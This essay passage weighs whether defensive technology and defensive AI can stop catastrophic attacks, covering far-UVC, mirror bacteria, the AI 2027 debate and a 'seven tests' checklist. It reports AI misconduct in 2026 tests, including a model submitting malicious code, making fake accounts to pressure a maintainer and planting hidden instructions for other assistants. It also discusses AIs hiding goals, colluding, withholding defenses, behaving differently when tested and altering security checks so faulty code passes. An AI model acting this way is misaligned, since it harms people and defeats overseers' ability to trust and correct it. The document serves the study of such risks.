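Immune systems recognize many pathogens by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the wild. None of the countermeasures they considered, including new drugs, seemed adequate. A drug might save some patients, but it would be impossible to treat all the plants and animals at risk.

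This argument is much more specific than the claim that some discovery will have no defense. It is still theoretical, because there are no mirror bacteria to test. They might grow poorly on ordinary food, though the scientists thought the bacteria could probably find enough that they could use. Deutsch would also point out that failing to find a defense doesn't prove that none is possible.

But little would be lost by not creating mirror bacteria now. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to create them, and saw few benefits that couldn't come from safer work, such as making individual mirror molecules for medicines. They recommended that no one create the bacteria unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe. Because the benefit is small and the bacteria could destroy much of life on Earth, the acceptable chance of failure is close to zero. It therefore makes sense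 to wait for a defense, even if you expect people to find one.

### The seven tests

1. Which attack, by whom? The best case for general defenses covers a small group that releases an airborne virus. It doesn't cover germs that spread through food or insects, or mirror bacteria in the wild.

2. By what steps does the defense stop it? An infected person breathes out virus, and a filter or lamp removes it before someone else breathes it in. The weakest step is at close range. At the American exposure limit for skin, spread over eight hours, far-UVC would take roughly one to two minutes to kill 90 percent of airborne germs, while someone across a table might inhale them within seconds. Masks would have to fill that gap.

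3. What does the next attack cost against the next defense? A second airborne virus wouldn't require a second set of lamps, so general defenses do far better here than interceptors or vaccines. A more contagious virus would still cost more to stop. If each case infected 15 people, as measles can, it would take four halvings instead of two.

4. What will the attacker do in reply? Esvelt warns that skilled attackers could evade known vaccines and drugs. Filters are harder to evade, because they catch particles whatever the germ inside. An attacker might turn to a disease that spreads some other way, but people already know how to interrupt many of those, as clean water does with cholera.

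5. What share of targets will be covered, and when? Coverage is very low today, and no country has a date for reaching 89 percent of contacts. Homes may be the hardest places to cover, since employers have a financial reason to protect offices but not their workers' kitchens.

6. What single fault would defeat every layer? A long power cut would stop lamps, air purifiers and powered respirators at the same time. Essential workers who didn't trust their masks might stay home, which could cause exactly such a power cut. Simple masks that need no electricity would help.

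7. What measurable result would show the claim false? Esvelt proposes installing far-UVC lamps at many sites, turning them on at a random half, and testing the occupants for infections over a year. Ships on long voyages would be especially informative because few people come and go. Each case of seasonal flu infects about 1.3 people, so a defense that halved transmission would bring that to 0.65 and end most outbreaks early. If ships with working lamps in every shared room had only 12 percent fewer flu infections, the lamps would almost certainly not be halving transmission.

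## Defensive AI: can the defender itself be relied on?

An AI model that protects a hospital's network could also attack it, either because someone tricked the model or because its training went wrong. An ultraviolet lamp, by contrast, may fail to kill a virus but won't spread one. People who rely on AI to stop dangerous AI therefore need evidence about the defender as well as the attack.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

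Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known supporter of the idea that good AI will stop bad AI. In June 2023, he told The Hub that people have always had countermeasures against bad actors. He said good people will have the more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". As an example, he cited social media companies, which already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

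In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told TIME that releasing AI openly would keep progress as fast as possible and so keep bad actors behind. He said that if someone built a harmful AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, much as police and armies do with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have that monopoly. They do, but the police can usually cope because one gunman can do only so much damage before they arrive.

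Most of this is the argument from greater resources, with the same gaps. Mistakes also matter less in removing propaganda, since a company that misses 1 percent of the posts can try again the next day. But LeCun's version also assumes that the good people's AI will do what they want. He expects this because he thinks people will have no reason to build machines with a drive to dominate.

In the interview with The Hub, though, LeCun called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by June 2028. The main defensive models, including Mythos, are still language models, so anyone who applies his optimism to them is applying it to a kind of AI he didn't trust.

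### Three weapons and three defenses

*AI 2027*, a detailed story published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, describes how superhuman AI might arrive. In the darker of its two endings, a company and the US government trust an AI that secretly has its own goals. In 2030, the AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread unnoticed through the world's cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

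Buterin responded in an essay that July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had led the group that wrote the scenario, reposted the essay on LessWrong and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, that a hostile superintelligence exists, but he denies that it would easily win and goes through its likely weapons one at a time.

Against germs, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that immediate warnings to infected people could cut it threefold, and that a general boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make

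4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A measles case that would have infected 15 people would then infect about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink. Machines that constantly sequence genetic material from the environment would make it hard for any germ to spread unnoticed. Coverage matters a great deal, as it does with masks and lamps. If these measures missed 10 percent of contacts, each measles case would still infect about 2.3 people.

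Buterin expects computer security to end up strongly favoring defenders against hackers. To protect people from persuasion, he wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a brilliant manipulator would then have help from an analyst only slightly less brilliant.

Buterin also has a good answer to the objection that these defenses would take too long to deploy. In *AI 2027*, AI transforms the world's industry by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in people's buildings. It would be inconsistent to assume that only the attacker's technology advances that quickly.

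He doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. An AI that already had a comfortable position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

This comes close to a mechanism-level case, and Kokotajlo accepted some of it. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than his story and that there would be more time for defenses if AI arrived more slowly. But he thought Buterin had shown only how people might survive the first attack, since France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots built by American and Chinese factories.

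### "It will find a way"

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that whatever method a hostile superintelligence chose would probably be better than any plan people can think of. Showing that three particular weapons might fail is therefore not very reassuring.

People often defend this argument by pointing out that you can be sure a top chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. That confidence is reasonable because the programs have a long record of beating people, but in almost all of those games the two sides began with equal pieces. If the program starts with only a king and you have a king and two rooks, you can win with one simple technique. Nobody, however clever, can beat a person who plays tic-tac-toe correctly. Since greater intelligence guarantees victory in some contests and is useless in others,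 the pessimist needs a reason to think that a fight against humanity is more like ordinary chess.

"It will find a way" is as general an argument as "something will turn up", since it includes no specific attack and no result that would prove it wrong. Someone who rejects "defenders will adapt" as too vague should also reject "it will find a way" as proof.

Suppose each of Buterin's three defenses independently has a 90 percent chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is then about 73 percent, which is far too low to depend on when failure could mean extinction. His list might also be incomplete. If there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker has a working method nobody listed, the chance that people are safe falls to 51 percent. The 30 percent is invented, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the chance is zero.

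Demski also objects that in *AI 2027*, the best AIs are all on the same side by the time people need the defenses, and people would be relying on those AIs to invent them. The AIs could fail to produce a crucial filter or produce one that doesn't work. Buterin's plan depends on these filters, so his supporters have to say who else would build them.

Tom Davidson, who defended much of Buterin's essay in the comments, suggested a way to notice if an AI was withholding good defenses. A company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what the omission meant. He compared them to the public today, which doesn't want any AI company to gain unaccountable power but can't agree on whether a particular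 company's behavior is a warning sign. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that a whole company demanding answers would have much more influence than a few outside critics. Kokotajlo granted this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders already trusted the AI, so the test's usefulness depends largely on whether people distrust the AI before they have proof against it.

### When every defender has the same fault

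Having several competing AIs would seem to solve this problem, since an honest one could expose the others. That depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of producing an AI that secretly works against people. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 percent.

If there is also a 10 percent chance that their shared training methods make every AI untrustworthy, the chance that none can be trusted rises to about 10 percent. Adding companies would hardly lower it, just as adding interceptors couldn't fix the common-cause failure in the missile example. Demski warned that companies train their models with similar methods and data.

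Finnveden feared that several hostile AIs would cooperate against people and divide what they won. Davidson thought one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, because courts would enforce a deal with people but not a deal between AIs plotting a crime. Another reader replied that people couldn't enforce a deal against a superintelligence once it no longer needed them. Nobody has evidence about how such AIs would bargain, so it would be unwise to count on them to betray one another.

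### Does the defender need the attacker's abilities?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post, proposes that an AI able to protect people indefinitely from hostile AI needs roughly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. The defender may need more or less of each capability, and it may need additional ones. For example, security services need people who can shoot, as terrorists do, but also people who can track suspects.

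The post gives three reasons. Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of how a system works. Both have to search for its weak points. Even a very unequal war contains equal fights, as when a patrol from a large army meets a guerrilla band of the same size. If the thesis is right, weak AI can't defend people against strong AI, and anyone who wants protection has to build something that could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Mythos Preview is one example, since it can both repair flaws and exploit them.

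The post's author suspects that the thesis is too strong and gives the best counterexample, which is that a defender can sometimes rule out a whole category of weakness without studying each one. For example, the people who proved the seL4 operating-system core correct didn't have to be better hackers than the team that attacked the helicopter, and someone can install an ultraviolet lamp without knowing how to design a germ.

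The thesis therefore seems wrong about defenses that people can finish before the attack. It is more plausible for defenses that must respond to what an attacker does, such as tracing an intruder or spotting a lie. This supports Buterin's preference for defenses that "armor the sheep" over ones that hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo agreed that armor is better when people can have it. But society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armor all day. He thinks superintelligence is similar, with safety depending on the most powerful AIs being trustworthy.

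### Powers that people may not grant

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considered what would happen if people had a powerful AI on their side. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of what people can.) Byrnes expected good AGIs to fail in many scenarios. Attacking might be easier than defending, the good AGIs might lack resources, and people might not trust them enough to let them act. They would also have to prevent bad AGIs from existing.

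Byrnes doubted that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That might leave only extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, setting up a massive defense system, or using a friendly AGI that people couldn't correct or shut down.

The problem of trust is easy to underestimate. In March 2021, Microsoft revealed that hackers were breaking into its Exchange email servers, and many owners were slow to remove the back doors the hackers had left. About six weeks later, the US government announced that a court had allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of American servers and delete the back doors without asking the owners first. The FBI didn't repair the underlying flaws, and the order didn't cover other countries. A defensive AI chasing copies of a hostile one across fifty countries might need similar permission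 in all of them within hours. The hostile AI wouldn't need permission from anyone. (Defenders can at least ask owners openly for help.)

People might also be right to refuse. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a hostile AI will cause a catastrophe, and that a defensive AI could cut this to 1 percent if it had the power to enter any computer. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the defender is untrustworthy and would use that power to cause a catastrophe. Granting the power would raise the total risk from 4 to about 6 percent. It would make people safer only if the chance that the defender is untrustworthy were below about 3 percent.

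Buterin's essay answers part of this argument. An air filter or a secure program doesn't need the authority to enter anyone's computer, and local governments could run their own defenses. But he acknowledges that this requires the local authorities to be independent of the hostile AI, and he thinks they might or might not be. Byrnes's reasons are more specific than "it will find a way", but his conclusion that only extreme measures might work needs evidence that each milder measure would fail, and nobody has tested most of them against anything like an AGI.

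### A six-month head start

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied to Kokotajlo's post that he doubted people would build the defenses in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. One missing defense doesn't prove much, and in April 2026 Anthropic did give defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, though a head start is useful only if defenders can do enough with it.

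Suppose defenders get a new AI six months before attackers get one as good, and they use it to harden half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 12 months. When the attackers catch up, the share still exposed is

2^(−6/12) ≈ 71 percent.

To get this down to 10 percent at the same pace, defenders would need a head start of about 40 months. Working faster would help a great deal:

| Head start | Half hardened every 3 months | Half hardened every 12 months | Half hardened every 24 months |
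|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 6 months | 25% | 71% | 84% |
| 12 months | 6% | 50% | 71% |
| 30 months | 0.1% | 18% | 42% |

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much time defenders would have. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs would lose if they were even six months behind a hostile one. He expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months, so a careful company could easily fall behind a careless one. In the table, a defender who uses three months of a six-month lead for that work has three months left for hardening, which leaves 84 percent of systems exposed.

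Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, because an AI takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would both take years. If a hostile AI needed another two years to build its robots after catching up, defenders would have 30 months, and the share exposed would fall to 18 percent. It is reasonable to hope for such a delay in attacks that need factories, but someone who wants to break into computers doesn't have to build anything first.

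Releasing AI openly, as LeCun wants, makes the problem harder. Open release gives the model to the most defenders, but attackers get it the same day, so defenders get no head start.

### How reliable are today's models?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made something like a safety case for its own models, arguing that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims that severe misalignment throughout a model (where the model pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had, the report says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so much of the case depends on detection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

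Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

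This is good news about 2026, but it doesn't support relying on defensive AI later. If the symmetry thesis is even partly right, an AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe may also be too weak to stop one. If an AI were strong enough for the job, the reviewers' main reason for thinking it safe would no longer apply.

That reason may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

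Testers have also directly observed models behaving badly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could solve a hacking puzzle, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

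Mythos 5 had described its targets as characters in the test, so the attack may have been a mistake. To check, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. The model was continuing from a summary of earlier work, and they added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

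Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models and found the same problem in six, including two from OpenAI. These six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. That may be a real improvement, but the researchers think it may be partly because this model more often recognized that someone might be testing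 its alignment.

These models had instructions to solve a hacking challenge, whereas a company would give a defensive AI a different job and leave the filters on. So the attack rates don't show how often a defensive AI would attack its owner. But the experiments show that a hospital can't find out what a model will do just by asking it. They also suggest that models from different companies can share a fault, which the argument about competing AIs has to rule out.

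Developers already use AI to look for this kind of behavior. After finding four other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an earlier scan had flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is encouraging, but a reviewer that caught only 47 percent of such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all four. Claude might also miss the cases that a similar model would consider harmless.

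Less dramatic failures could matter too, because a defensive AI would have to do an enormous number of tasks. If a model cheated on only 0.8 percent of its tasks and repaired 1,000 security flaws, it would cheat on about eight of the repairs. It might, for example, change a security check so that a faulty program passed. An AI that cuts corners wouldn't necessarily help an attacker on purpose, but attackers could still get in through the flaws it left.

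### The seven tests

1. Which attack, by whom? LeCun's argument works best against a criminal with a weaker AI. The attacker in *AI 2027* is the most powerful AI in the world, and the government trusts it. Success against the criminal would be very weak evidence of success against that AI.

2. By what steps does the defense stop it? To resist a manipulative message, a person's own AI has to analyze it, recognize the manipulation and explain it, and the person has to believe the explanation. The weakest step comes earlier, because someone has to build a capable and loyal AI while the strongest ones may be working against the project.

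3. What does the next attack cost against the next defense? For a lamp or a proved program, one defense can stop many attacks. For an AI that must check every message, each new message costs something to check. If writing one and checking one both cost a cent, richer defenders can keep up. If a reliable check takes 1,000 times as much computing as the message, they may not.

4. What will the attacker do in reply? It may attack the defensive AI. During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions, so this has already happened on a small scale.

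5. What share of targets will be covered, and when? With a six-month lead and a 12-month halving time, 29 percent of the vulnerable systems would be safe when attackers caught up. Nobody knows the real lead or the real halving time for most defenses, and nobody can promise that a trustworthy company will be the one in front.

6. What single fault would defeat every layer? If the same AI writes the software, checks it and watches the network, one flaw in its training could compromise all three. Using models from different companies would help less if those companies trained them in similar ways. Filters, locks and switches that work without AI would help more.

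7. What measurable result would show the claim false? A company could predict that in 2028 its defensive AI will keep the newest rival model out of 95 of 100 realistic networks, even if the defender is six months older. It could also promise that the AI will sabotage or fake its work less than once in 1,000 tasks. By the rule of three, about 3,000 tasks without a failure would support this promise, but only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognized the simulation too often.
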